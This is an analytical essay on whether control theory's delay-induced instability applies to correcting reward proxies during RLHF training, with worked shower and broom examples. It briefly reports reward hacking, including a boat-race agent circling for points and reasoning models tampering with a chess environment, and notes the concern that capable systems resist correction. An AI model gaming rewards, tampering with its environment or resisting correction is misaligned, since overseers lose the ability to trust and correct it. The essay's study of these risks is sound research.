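# Delay-induced instability in feedback control, and whether it applies to correcting a reward proxy

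## The correction of a reward proxy as a feedback loop

A feedback loop measures an error and acts to reduce it. If the measurement or the action comes late enough, the corrections make the error larger, which is called delay-induced instability. Engineers encounter this in heating systems, aircraft and chemical plants, and have a well-developed theory of it. People who train AI systems do something that looks similar. They score a system's behaviour with an imperfect measure, discover some time later that the system has learned to game it, and fix the measure while training continues. It is an open question whether the engineers' theory applies to this process.

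### A shower with a long pipe

The household example is a shower whose hot water arrives late. A bather finds the water too cold and turns up the hot tap. Nothing happens, because the hot water is still in the pipe, so the bather turns the tap further. Then the hot water arrives and there is far too much of it. Budd (2021), in *The shower equation*, puts the situation in one line:

dT(t)/dt = −k · T(t − d)

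Here T is the difference between the water's temperature and a comfortable one, k is how strongly the bather reacts to a given discomfort, and d is the time the water spends in the pipe. How the temperature changes now depends on what the bather felt d seconds ago.

Suppose the water is 10 degrees too cold, and each second the bather turns the tap enough to correct the mix by a tenth of the error they feel, which is one degree per second at first. If the water takes 20 seconds to travel through the pipe, the bather adds 20 degrees before feeling any change and another 5 while the water warms, when only 10 were needed. The water therefore peaks at 15 degrees too hot, and the next swing takes it to almost 21 degrees too cold. With a five-second delay, the water settles at a comfortable temperature under the same rule. If nobody had touched the tap, the water would have stayed 10 degrees too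 cold.

Engineers call the thing under control the *plant*; here it is the pipes and the water in them. The bather is the *controller*, the bather's skin is the *sensor*, and the tap is the *actuator*, the part through which the controller acts. The *gain* is the size of the correction for a given error (k in the equation). The travel time in the pipe is *dead time*, a delay during which a correction has no visible effect. With a *lag*, the response begins at once but takes time to build up, as when a radiator warms a cold room, so the controller gets early evidence that the last correction is working. The bather has no such evidence during dead time and is therefore tempted to turn the tap again. An *overcorrection* is a correction that carries the plant past its target, so that an opposite one becomes necessary.

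The standard textbook *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) describes control as a loop of sensing, computation and actuation. In its thermostat example, heaters and sensors respond late, so a good thermostat switches the heat off before the room reaches the chosen temperature. Feedback can make a precise machine out of imprecise parts, but it can also cause oscillations or runaway behaviour.

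### Rewards learned from people

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-reward behaviour more likely. The *policy* is the system being trained, viewed as a rule that turns inputs into outputs. For a chatbot, the policy is the language model.

Nobody knows how to write down a formula for a helpful answer or a well-scrambled egg. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore replaces the hand-written reward with a model of people's preferences, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it. The modern form goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a game-playing agent, and asked which clip was better. A second neural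 network, the *reward model*, learned to predict the choices. It gives each clip a score r, and the predicted probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If two options have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred, and an option that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. The policy then trains on these scores instead of on human judgments, which makes the method practical because the raters judged less than 1% of what the agent did. The procedure is the same with language models, except that people compare two written answers.

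The reward model is a *proxy*, a measurable score that stands in for what people want. An *exploit* is a behaviour that raises the proxy without serving its purpose, and *reward hacking* is finding and using one. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) describes the best-known case, in which an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners went in circles collecting checkpoint rewards and never finished the race. It also cites newer cases, in which reasoning models told to beat a chess engine tampered with the chess environment once they judged that they could not win legally.

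The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, exam results track knowledge fairly well until students have strong enough reasons to cheat. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this divergence in language models. As optimization against the proxy continued, the score from a "gold" model that stood in for human judgement first rose and then fell.

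Goodhart's law describes a tendency and has exceptions. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varied the environment, the true reward and the proxy across a large set of small simulated tasks, such as grid worlds and decision trees. The true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how the tasks were sampled and shouldn't be read as a rate for language models, but it does show that a flawed proxy can be optimized hard without the true reward dropping.

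Improving the proxy before training starts may take an impractical number of human comparisons. Let M be the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K a measure of how far training has moved the policy from its starting point. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that, in a simplified model, the real improvement grows roughly like the square root of whichever is smaller, K or log M. Their experiments with language models fit the same curve closely. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization brings no improvement and risks harm. Doubling the K at which this happens requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, which would take their largest set from 300,000 to about 90 billion.

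### Repair instead of perfection

The optimistic reply is that the proxy need not be perfect if people keep correcting it. RLHF included such correction from the start. Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour throughout training, and found that this kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. When they trained the reward model in advance and left it unchanged, the results could be bizarre. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless volleys. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls these two arrangements online and offline RLHF, respectively.

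The clearest statement of the reply in terms of control theory is in a February 2025 essay on AI systems that keep learning or improve themselves. The essay describes an imaginary world without the idea of feedback, where engineers try to reach Mars by launching a rocket at exactly the right angle. Turbulence and small variations in thrust push the rocket off course, and it misses by millions of kilometres. The physicists there conclude that nobody can ever hit Mars, and given their method they are right. Real spacecraft reach Mars because they measure their deviation on the way and correct it. On this view, much pessimism about alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend) comes from planning as if no correction were possible after launch. Feedback makes a system far less sensitive to its starting point. It also works with a crude model of the plant, provided that the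 controls push in a known direction, so that a dial marked "go left" does turn the system left.

That is a good argument against demanding perfection in advance, but a rocket is an easy case. Navigators can measure its position, the target is a planet whose orbit they know, and the craft gains nothing from errors in its instruments. Delay hardly matters either, because a radio signal takes at most about 22 minutes to reach Mars, while a small error in course grows slowly and predictably over a cruise of many months. The essay warns that long delays can make a controllable system uncontrollable, but points out that people can pause an AI system between rounds of training, which they cannot do with a rocket.

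*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) goes further and argues that formal control theory should be central to alignment research. In its worked example, a model's parameters change at each step by a chosen correction plus random noise. The controller has to keep a single safety score, such as a measure of toxicity, near a target. The score is a weighted sum of the parameters plus more noise. Textbook methods then give the best possible correction. But the example assumes most of what is in dispute: that the designer knows how the parameters produce the score, that the score measures what it is supposed to measure, and that each correction takes effect at the next step.

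Perrier responds to two obvious objections. The first is that real models have billions of parameters and behave in highly nonlinear ways. He answers that approximate models can still provide useful safety bounds. The second is Goodhart's law. He answers that it affects every method based on optimization, and that robust control has tools for worst cases. This second answer seems weak because robust methods protect against errors within a range the designer specified in advance, and an exploit is usually something the designer did not think of.

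Maier and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. They write the proxy as the true goal plus a discrepancy, and ask which of the two has the heavier tail, meaning which takes extreme values more often. If the goal does, optimizing the proxy hard still helps. If the discrepancy does, the highest proxy scores increasingly come from large discrepancies, and beyond some point further optimization does harm. Nobody can calculate that point, because the true goal can't be written down. They therefore call for a principled limit on optimization, such as stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin.

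This case against repair is incomplete, because a bather doesn't need to predict when the water will turn cold, only to notice soon enough that it has. Maier and colleagues add a reason to fear that people may notice too late, since they expect capable systems to resist correction and the loss of control to be irreversible. So a good part of the disagreement is about what people can observe and how quickly they can act on it.

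### The loop, part by part

The comparison only works if each part of the shower has a counterpart in training.

| Part | In the shower | In proxy correction | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | Pipes and water | The policy and its training process | Good, except that this plant learns |
| State | Water temperature | How far the policy exploits the proxy | Doubtful: may not be one quantity |
| Target | A comfortable temperature | The behaviour people want | Doubtful: nobody can state it fully |
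| Sensor | Skin | People or programs that inspect outputs | Partial: an exploit may fool them |
| Controller | The bather | People or programs that choose a repair | Good, but without a fixed gain |
| Actuator | The hot tap | A new reward model, rule or penalty, followed by more training | Fair: side effects are common |
| Delay | Travel time in the pipe | Time from the appearance of an exploit until its repair affects the policy | Good, but it varies from case to case |

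The last row defines the *correction delay*, measured in days or training updates. It includes both dead time and lag. During the dead time, the policy goes on training against the old proxy while people notice the exploit, work out its cause and collect new judgements. The lag follows once the new proxy is in place, because the policy takes many updates to unlearn the exploit. In the design of Christiano and colleagues, the policy, the human comparisons and the reward model run as three asynchronous processes, so the policy always trains on a reward model that reflects somewhat older behaviour.

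The most doubtful entry is the state, the gap between proxy and truth. Aouad and colleagues can plot this gap because they use a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of the human judge and treat its scores as the truth. Ordinary training has no such judge to consult, so people cannot see the gap. There may also be more than one gap. Maier and colleagues argue that the discrepancy can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves open, so repairing one may do nothing for the others.

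Overcorrection also requires an error that has an opposite, as when water goes from too hot to too cold. Some exploits have an opposite. A policy that earns reward by writing long answers may, after a heavy penalty on length, write answers that are too short. Tampering with a chess program has no opposite, so although a correction there can fail or cause some different trouble, it is hard to see how it could overshoot.

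*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies to AI a safety engineering method that treats accidents as failures of control. It covers systems already in use, where the actuators include changes to a model's standing instructions, replacement by a retrained model and emergency shutdown. The sensor's feedback in such a loop can be missing, wrong or manipulated. A room thermometer may also be slow or badly calibrated, but a policy under training, unlike a room, benefits when a false reading raises its reward.

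Control theorists also study a different loop, in which the AI is the controller rather than the plant, as it is in proxy correction. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) analyses AI agents that steer machinery, and finds that adaptation, switching between strategies and delay jointly affect stability.

Even where the parts do correspond, delay may be harmless. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) contains a result of that kind for a controller that keeps the average loss of an overseen system close to a chosen limit. If reports of losses arrive up to D rounds late, the guarantee after t rounds weakens only by a term proportional to D/(t + 1), which shrinks as the rounds go by. But the average can stay near its limit while the loss itself swings back and forth. The guarantee therefore leaves open whether repairing a reward proxy late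 only lets its errors last longer or creates errors that would not otherwise have occurred.

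## How a delay turns correction into oscillation

When corrections are proportional to the measured error, the delay multiplied by the strength of the correction determines whether a late correction only prolongs the error or makes it grow. Control theory gives the exact threshold, and most of the derivation needs only school trigonometry.

### Waves that arrive late

The derivation follows one sine wave around the loop. This is enough because any fluctuation is a sum of sine waves of different frequencies, and a *linear* loop, in which doubling the error doubles the response, acts on each wave separately.

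Let the error be sin(ωt), where ω is the frequency in radians per second and 2π radians make a full cycle. After a dead time τ the wave becomes

sin(ω(t − τ)) = sin(ωt − ωτ)

Delaying a sine wave by a time τ doesn't change its height. Its *phase lag*, the part of a cycle by which it trails the original, is ωτ, where ω is the wave's angular frequency. *Time delays* (Frazzoli, 2010) plots a wave with a ten-second period and delays it by 2.5 seconds, which puts it a quarter of a cycle behind (90 degrees, or π/2 radians). The same delay would put a wave with a five-second period half a cycle behind, so its peaks would fall on the original's troughs.

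A controller pushes against the error it measures. If the error is oscillating and the push arrives half a cycle late, the error has changed sign by then, and the push reinforces it. Whether the oscillation then grows depends on the *loop gain*, the factor by which one trip through the sensor, controller and plant multiplies its amplitude. If the loop gain is 0.5, each trip halves the oscillation and it dies out. If the loop gain is exactly one, the oscillation sustains itself, and if it is more than one, the oscillation grows. The loop gain varies with frequency, since most plants respond less to fast changes than to slow ones.

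### Gain, phase and delay margins

The *gain margin* of a stable loop is the factor by which its gain could rise before the loop gain reaches one at the frequency where the phase lag is 180 degrees. The *phase margin* is the additional lag the loop could take at the *crossover frequency*, where the loop gain equals one, before the total lag reaches 180 degrees. For example, a loop with 120 degrees of lag at crossover has a phase margin of 60 degrees.

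The *delay margin* is the extra dead time a stable loop can take before it becomes unstable, and it follows from the other two quantities. Dead time does not change the height of any wave, so the crossover frequency ω_c stays where it was. The only effect there is an extra lag of ω_c·τ. The loop reaches its limit when this lag has used up the phase margin:

delay margin = phase margin (in radians) / crossover frequency

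*Delay and delay margin* gives the example of a loop with a phase margin of about 100 degrees (1.75 radians) and a crossover frequency of 0.5 radians per second. Its delay margin is 1.75/0.5, or about 3.5 seconds. Increasing the gain tenfold raises the crossover frequency to 5 radians per second and reduces the phase margin to 85 degrees, which leaves a delay margin of only 0.3 seconds. Higher gain usually has both effects, and each reduces the delay margin.

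If the loop gain is below one at every frequency, there is no crossover and no delay can make the loop unstable. Some loops have several crossover frequencies. Gündeş and Özbay (2020), in *Controller redesign for delay margin improvement*, compute the ratio at each and take the smallest. They also point out that, for a plant that is stable without control, a controller with zero gain has an infinite delay margin, although such a controller corrects nothing.

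### The shower equation solved

Budd's equation for the shower, with x for the error and τ for the time in the pipe, is

dx/dt = −k·x(t − τ)

Without the delay, x would shrink toward zero and never cross it, because the correction fades along with the error. The delay means the controller is still responding to an old error when x reaches zero. Mirkin (2024), in *Time Delays in Control Systems*, explains this in terms of memory, since predicting a delay's output requires the whole record of its input over the last τ seconds. A bather whose water is the right temperature now may therefore still have a pipe full of water that is too hot.

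To find where the swings stop dying out, suppose that x = sin(ωt) is a solution. The left side, ω·cos(ωt), is a wave of height ω that runs a quarter of a cycle ahead of x. The right side is a wave of height k. The minus sign puts it half a cycle ahead of x and the delay pulls it back by ωτ. The two sides match only if ω = k and ωτ = π/2. The boundary is therefore at

kτ = π/2 ≈ 1.57

and the period there is 2π/ω = 4τ. The margins give the same answer. The plant adds up corrections over time, which costs a quarter of a cycle at every frequency and makes the loop gain k/ω. The crossover is then at ω = k with a phase margin of π/2, so the delay margin is π/(2k).

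At this boundary the delay is a quarter of a cycle, so whenever the error passes through zero, the controller is still responding to the last peak and applies its strongest correction when none is needed.

A second boundary separates loops that overshoot from loops that do not. Suppose the error decays steadily, x = e^(−rt). Substituting this gives r = k·e^(rτ), or kτ = rτ·e^(−rτ). Since y·e^(−y) peaks at 1/e, when y = 1, steady decay is possible only if kτ ≤ 1/e ≈ 0.37. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) proves with elementary calculus that an error which starts out constant decays without oscillating in this range, and cites an earlier result that the error must oscillate beyond it. In the table, the bather again corrects a tenth of the felt error per second (k = 0.1).

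| kτ | What happens to the error | Delay for the bather |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.37 | Falls to zero without crossing it | Up to 3.7 seconds |
| 0.37 to 1.57 | Overshoots, with swings that die out | 3.7 to 15.7 seconds |
| 1.57 | Swings steadily with period 4τ | 15.7 seconds, period 63 seconds |
| Above 1.57 | Swings ever more widely | More than 15.7 seconds |

In the earlier example, the five-second pipe has kτ = 0.5, so the water overshoots by about 0.4 degrees before it settles. The 20-second pipe has kτ = 2.

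Only the product kτ matters because the values of k and τ both depend on the unit of time. If time is measured in units of the delay, the equation becomes dx/ds = −(kτ)·x(s − 1), whose only parameter is kτ. This is the total correction, as a multiple of the original error, that the controller issues before it can measure any result. A long delay is therefore harmless if the corrections are weak enough, as are strong corrections if they take effect quickly. A team that corrects a tenth of the measured error per day with a ten-day delay has the same kτ as a program that corrects a tenth per second with a ten-second delay.

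### Corrections made in steps

People and programs that repair a proxy usually act in rounds. The stepwise version of the loop is

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t − d)

where k is the fraction of the measured error corrected in each step and d is the number of steps by which the measurement is out of date. Hrabalová and Tomášek, in *On stability regions of the modified midpoint method for a linear delay differential equation*, credit Levin and May with the exact condition for stability when d is at least one, and the same formula also covers d = 0:

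0 < k < 2·cos(dπ/(2d + 1))

The upper limits on the correction, as a multiple of the error, are 2, 1, 0.618 and 0.445 for d = 0, 1, 2 and 3. A controller with current information can correct almost twice the error each time and still settle eventually, but correcting two thirds of the error is too much when the information is two steps old.

When d = 1, substituting x(t) = z^t gives the quadratic equation z² − z + k = 0. For k up to 1/4, the roots are real and the error dies away without oscillating. For larger k, the roots are a complex pair whose product is k, so each has size √k. The error then oscillates, and the height of the swings changes by a factor of √k at every step, so they shrink if k is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. The table starts from an error that has been at 10 for some time.

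| Step | k = 0.25 | k = 0.8 | k = 1 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | −6.0 | −10 | −14.0 |
| 3 | 3.1 | −7.6 | −10 | −11.6 |
| 4 | 1.9 | −2.8 | 0 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 10 | 19.1 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 10 | 12.9 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 0 | −10.1 |
| 8 | 0.2 | −1.5 | −10 | −25.5 |
| 9 | 0.1 | −3.8 | −10 | −13.4 |
| 10 | 0.1 | −2.6 | 0 | 17.2 |

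After one step, the controller with k = 0.8 looks much better than the one with k = 0.25. After ten steps, the k = 0.8 controller still has an error of 2.6, while the other has almost no error left.

For long delays, the limit on k is close to π/(2d + 1), so k·(d + ½) is close to π/2 at the limit. This matches the continuous result, with half a step added to the delay because each correction stays fixed until the next one.

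The same equation also applies to training neural networks. When many machines train one network without waiting for each other, each computes a gradient, the direction in which the parameters should change, from parameters that the others have since updated. Giladi, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2019), in *At Stability's Edge*, show that near a minimum of the training error, this process reduces to the stepwise loop above, with k replaced by the learning rate (the size of each update) multiplied by the sharpness of the minimum (how steeply the error rises around it). They trained an image classifier without delay until it settled, then introduced delays and tried different learning rates. The highest learning rate at which the network stayed at its minimum fell in inverse proportion to the delay, as the formula predicts. In their calculations, the inverse relation also held for the average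 delay when individual delays varied at random, which matters here because correction delays vary too.

*PipeMare* (2019) gives the same limit for training in which different machines hold different layers of the network. *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier for Large-Scale Asynchronous Pipeline Parallel LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that a delay of one step is no obstacle even at large scale. That fits the formula, in which one step of delay lowers the limit only from 2 to 1.

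A one-line model works for a network with millions of parameters, which is encouraging, but Giladi and colleagues apply it close to a minimum, where the network behaves almost linearly. Their controller is also an algorithm with a known step size, whereas nobody has measured k for a team that rewrites a reward model.

### Why a lag is safer than dead time

The faster the wave, the more phase lag dead time adds, with no upper limit. A single lag, such as the gradual warming of a room, never adds more than a quarter of a cycle. In Frazzoli's example, the plant has a lag of one second and settles by itself. Without dead time, a controller that pushes in proportion to the error can use any gain and the loop stays stable. With one second of dead time, the loop becomes unstable above a gain of 2.26. For the same plant with 0.2 seconds of dead time, *Delay and delay margin* puts the limit at about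 8.4.

The shower equation shows the same difference between a lag and a dead time. Suppose the controller has a lag, so that it responds to a running average of past errors in which recent errors count most and the average age is T. Haskovec cites kT ≤ 1/4 as the condition for avoiding oscillation, slightly stricter than the 1/e for dead time. Above 1/4 the error oscillates but always settles, however large kT becomes, because the average includes recent errors as well as old ones. The lag and the accumulation in the plant each contribute at most a quarter of a cycle of delay, and together they never quite reach half a cycle. With a dead time of length T, the loop is unstable once kT exceeds 1.57.

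Lags in series lack this protection. Åström and Murray show a plant made of three equal lags that becomes unstable at a gain of 8 with no dead time. Engineers therefore treat a string of small lags as if it were dead time. Skogestad and Grimholt (2012), in *The SIMC Method for Smooth PID Controller Tuning*, fold the smaller lags into an "effective delay". By their rule, lags of 1 and 0.2 minutes become one lag of 1.1 minutes plus a dead time of 0.1 minutes. Proxy correction can also involve a string of stages, in which people sample outputs, judge them, retrain the reward model and then train the policy on it. Even if each stage responds gradually, together they may behave much like dead time.

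### Using the past and the trend

So far the controller has responded only to the latest measurement. The standard industrial controller has up to three terms:

correction = k_p·(error) + k_i·(sum of past errors) + k_d·(rate of change of the error)

These are *proportional*, *integral* and *derivative* action, together called PID control. Proportional action alone usually leaves some error, since a heater that runs only when the room is too cold can keep supplying heat only if the room stays slightly cold. In Åström and Murray's plant with three lags, gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave 50%, 33% and 17% of the error, and the response oscillates more as the gain rises. Integral action removes this remaining error because the correction keeps growing as long as any error persists. It also adds phase lag, because it sums old errors along with new ones. The bather unknowingly uses integral action. The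 error sets how fast the tap turns, so the tap's position reflects all the errors felt so far.

Derivative action adds T_d times the error's rate of change to the error, which predicts what the error will be in T_d seconds if it keeps changing at the same rate. A bather who feels the water warming quickly can likewise ease the tap back before it gets too hot. This counteracts phase lag up to a point. In a simulation in the textbook chapter *PID Control*, increasing T_d at first made the oscillations die out faster, but increasing it too far made them worse again.

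Noise also limits the method. The chapter's example is a measurement sin(t) + a·sin(ωt), where the first term is the signal and the second is noise. Its rate of change is cos(t) + aω·cos(ωt), so the noise has grown by a factor of ω relative to the signal. Noise of 1% that fluctuates a hundred times faster than the signal becomes as large as the signal. A filter can smooth the noise, but it adds lag. A team that uses a few hundred outputs a week to estimate how often a policy exploits its proxy would face the same difficulty, because the change from one week to the next could easily be mostly chance.

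Dead time makes derivative action less useful, because the trend it relies on is as old as the measurement it comes from. According to Åström and Murray, derivative action helps considerably where lags dominate but has little effect where dead time does. They cite a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, China, in which 94.4% of the controllers used only proportional and integral action and 3.7% also used derivative action. When dead times are long, engineers use a model of the plant to predict its behavior.

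### The price of a safe gain

The simplest remedy for a delay is a lower gain. For a plant that accumulates corrections, Skogestad and Grimholt recommend setting the gain times the delay to 0.5, about a third of the limit of 1.57. They call this "tight control", so even a fast industrial loop stays well below the limit. The margin allows for errors in the estimated delay, since the actual delay could be roughly three times the estimate before the loop became unstable.

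With a correction delay of two weeks, that setting means correcting a quarter of the measured error per week. An error that appears suddenly would go uncorrected for two weeks, then fall to half its original size after four weeks and to an eighth after six. Only a shorter delay would improve both the initial wait and the later correction, because stronger corrections would not shorten the wait and, if strong enough, would make the later correction worse.

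Gündeş and Özbay show the trade-off by redesigning a controller to tolerate more delay. As the delay margin rose from 1.32 seconds to 1.62 and then 2.07, the loop's settling time rose from 12.4 seconds to 15 and then 17.6. Their simulations assume no delay, so the redesigned loop settles more slowly even when nothing is late.

Engineers often find the limit by experiment. The Ziegler–Nichols method raises the proportional gain until the loop oscillates steadily, then uses half that gain. Åström and Murray find the resulting loops too fragile. Their rule for a controller with proportional and integral action sets the proportional gain at 16% of the gain that produces steady oscillation.

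Lowering the gain restores stability because these plants hold steady or settle without correction. If errors grow on their own, too low a gain also leaves the loop unstable.

### Why the swings stop growing

In the linear equations, the swings of an unstable loop grow forever, but a real tap opens only so far. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Stability* explains that the swings grow exponentially until some nonlinearity, such as this limit, stops them. The system then either sticks at an extreme or goes into a *limit cycle*, a sustained oscillation of constant size.

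*Saturation*, an actuator's inability to exceed its maximum, produces a limit cycle. While the swings are small, the correction is proportional to the error and the loop gain is above one, so the swings grow. Once the actuator reaches its maximum, a larger error no longer produces a larger correction. The effective gain, meaning the correction divided by the error, then falls as the swings widen, until one trip around the loop returns a wave of the same height. The oscillation stays at that size because wider swings shrink and narrower ones grow.

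The simplest example of this oscillation comes from a controller that can only push fully one way or fully the other. Suppose it moves the error at a constant rate c, always against the sign of the error τ seconds ago. When the error crosses zero, the controller keeps pushing in the same direction for τ seconds, so the error overshoots by cτ. The error then takes τ seconds to return to zero and overshoots by cτ on the other side. It therefore swings between −cτ and +cτ with a period of 4τ. If a bather changes the water temperature this way at one degree per second, and the pipe delays each change by 20 seconds, the temperature swings 20 degrees in each direction every 80 seconds. The swings never die out, and only changing the temperature more slowly or shortening the pipe makes them smaller. A proxy repair that people can only switch on or off, such as a ban on some phrase, resembles this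 controller more than the proportional one.

Engineers also produce such oscillations on purpose, to tune controllers. Åström and Murray describe commercial controllers that, at the push of a button, switch briefly to on/off control, measure the size and period of the resulting oscillations, and use them to calculate suitable gains.

Saturation can also add delay. In Åström and Murray's simulation of cruise control, a car climbs a hill so steep that full throttle is barely enough. The integral term keeps growing while the throttle is at its maximum. When the car returns to the right speed, the integral term is still large enough to keep the throttle fully open, so the car overshoots considerably before settling. The remedy for this *windup* is to stop accumulating error that the actuator cannot act on.

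The period of an oscillation is therefore a clue to its cause. *When is star formation episodic?* (2008) models star formation using a nonlinear equation with delayed feedback, and finds oscillations with periods of about four to five times the delay. Frazzoli's lagged plant, at the edge of stability, oscillates with a period of about three times the delay. If delay causes the swings in a repeatedly repaired proxy, their period should be a few times the correction delay, and it should shorten when people repair the proxy sooner.

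## Errors that grow by themselves set a limit on delay

In the shower, a gentle enough correction works for a pipe of any length, because the error does not grow if left alone. But a broom balanced on a palm keeps tipping further unless the hand corrects it. An exploit can spread in a similar way, because the more often a policy produces it, the more often training rewards it. Engineers call a plant *unstable* if its errors grow when left alone. A gentle correction may be too weak for such a plant, and beyond a certain delay no fixed gain works.

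### Too little gain and too much

The simplest model adds one term to the shower equation:

dx/dt = a·x − k·x(t − τ)

Without correction the error grows as e^(at), which doubles it every 0.69/a units of time. The correction has to outpace this growth, so k must exceed a even when there is no delay. With a delay, k also has an upper limit. As before, the limit is where the loop can sustain a steady wave, x = sin(ωt). Substituting this and matching the sine and cosine parts gives

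a = k·cos(ωτ) and ω = k·sin(ωτ)

Dividing the second equation by the first gives tan(ωτ) = ω/a, or

aτ = ωτ / tan(ωτ)

The tangent of an angle between 0 and 90 degrees is larger than the angle in radians, so the right-hand side is below 1. For any gain above a, the loop is stable at zero delay and loses stability as the delay increases to the value where the steady wave first becomes possible. That delay is always shorter than 1/a, so a fixed gain can stabilize the loop only if aτ < 1.

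Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025) prove this limit in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* and remark that the literature does not state it explicitly. The exact condition for each gain is older, and Bernard (2009), in *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops*, credits it to Hayes. This condition gives the following ranges.

| aτ | Gains that stabilize the loop | Growth of an uncorrected error during one delay |
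|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | a to 15a | 1.1 times |
| 0.25 | a to 5.7a | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | a to 2.5a | 1.6 times |
| 0.8 | a to 1.38a | 2.2 times |
| 0.9 | a to 1.17a | 2.5 times |
| 1 or more | None | 2.7 times or more |

Lowering the gain, the standard remedy for delay, can therefore backfire. At aτ = 0.8, cutting the gain by a third from anywhere in the range brings it below a. Someone watching the error grow also can't easily tell whether the correction is too weak or too strong, though a correction that is too weak lets the error grow steadily in one direction, while one that is too strong usually makes it swing back and forth.

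Much the same limit holds if the correction builds up gradually. If the controller responds to a running average of past errors whose average age is T, the loop is stable when aT < 1 and k > a, with no upper limit on the gain. Bernard proves more generally that if a loop is stable with a single fixed delay, it is also stable when the correction's effects are spread over many delays with the same average. This is mildly reassuring for proxy correction, where a repair takes effect over many updates.

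### How much a cleverer controller can gain

A controller can also use trends and its memory of earlier measurements. Middleton and Miller (2007) studied how much this helps *linear time-invariant* (LTI) controllers, which are linear controllers whose rule never changes, such as PID controllers with fixed settings. A loop's delay margin is the extra dead time it can take. In *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, Middleton and Miller proved that no LTI controller can have a delay margin above 2/p if the plant contains an error that grows as e^(pt), which engineers call a real unstable pole at p. In the equation above, p equals a, so the best LTI controller tolerates twice the delay that a fixed gain can.

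The proof replaces the delay with a simple filter that also shifts waves without changing their height. The filter has an adjustable setting ε and adds a phase lag of 2·arctan(εω) to a wave of frequency ω. When ε reaches 1/p, the growing error no longer reaches the controller, so the loop must have become unstable at or before that setting. When the loop first becomes unstable, a wave of some frequency ω sustains itself. A delay of 2·arctan(εω)/ω gives that wave the same lag, so it also makes the wave sustain itself. Because arctan(x) is less than x for positive x, this delay is less than 2ε, and so less than 2/p.

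Derivative action shows where the factor of two comes from. If the controller's correction is k times the error plus b times the error's rate of change, the delay margin comes close to (1 + b)/a when k is barely above a. This approaches 2/a as b approaches 1. But b is also the loop gain at very high frequencies, so when b is near 1, a small error in the model of the plant can destabilize the loop. A small drop in gain can also destabilize it when k is barely above a. Middleton and Miller say the controller that approaches their bound is not meant for practical use.

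The bound is *tight* (controllers can come arbitrarily close to it) if the plant has only one unstable pole and does not initially respond in the wrong direction. If the plant does initially respond in the wrong direction, the maximum margin is smaller and can shrink to zero. If the only unstable poles are at zero, as in the shower, there is no maximum.

If a broom balanced upright has all its weight at the top, its tilt grows at a rate of √(g/L), where g is the acceleration of gravity and L is the broom's length. The bound of 2/p is then 0.64 seconds for a one-metre broom and 0.20 seconds for a 10-centimetre stick. *Stability, Delays and Multiple Characteristic Roots in Dynamical Systems* (Niculescu, Boussaada and colleagues, 2021) gives a limit of √(2L/g) for a controller that uses only the angle and its rate of change. That is 0.45 seconds for the broom and 0.14 seconds for the stick,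 and the second figure is shorter than most people's reaction time.

The exact maximum delay for more complicated plants was still unknown in 2019, when Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist reviewed the problem in *An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay*. Since 2007, researchers have tightened both the upper and lower bounds on this maximum. Qi, Zhu and Chen (2017), in *Fundamental Limits on Uncertain Delays*, looked for ranges of delay that a single LTI controller can handle, including delays that vary over time. Ringh and colleagues developed a method for finding larger guaranteed ranges. *Delay Margin of Low-Order Systems Achievable by PID Controllers* gives exact margins for PID control of simple unstable plants.

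### Unknown delays and known ones

The 2/p bound limits how much uncertainty about the delay a single controller can tolerate. A controller with a delay margin of 10 seconds must work, unchanged, for every delay from zero to 10 seconds. The bound does not rule out controlling an unstable plant with a longer delay.

If the controller knows the delay, it can respond to a prediction instead of an old measurement. For the equation above, the prediction is

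x(t + τ) = e^(aτ)·x(t) − (the effect of corrections already on their way)

Kunisch and Rodrigues use a general version of this formula, which in principle works for any τ. But no correction can take effect until the delay is over, and by then the error has grown by a factor of e^(aτ), which is 20 for a delay of 3/a. The prediction also multiplies measurement mistakes by 20, and if the controller's estimate of a is 10% too high, it uses a factor of 27 instead. So knowing the delay removes the sharp limit, but the error and the effect of measurement mistakes still grow exponentially with the delay.

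Correcting a reward proxy involves both known and unknown delays. A team that reviews dated samples of a policy's outputs knows how old its evidence is, but it usually doesn't know how many updates the policy will need to respond to a repair, especially if the team has never repaired that kind of exploit.

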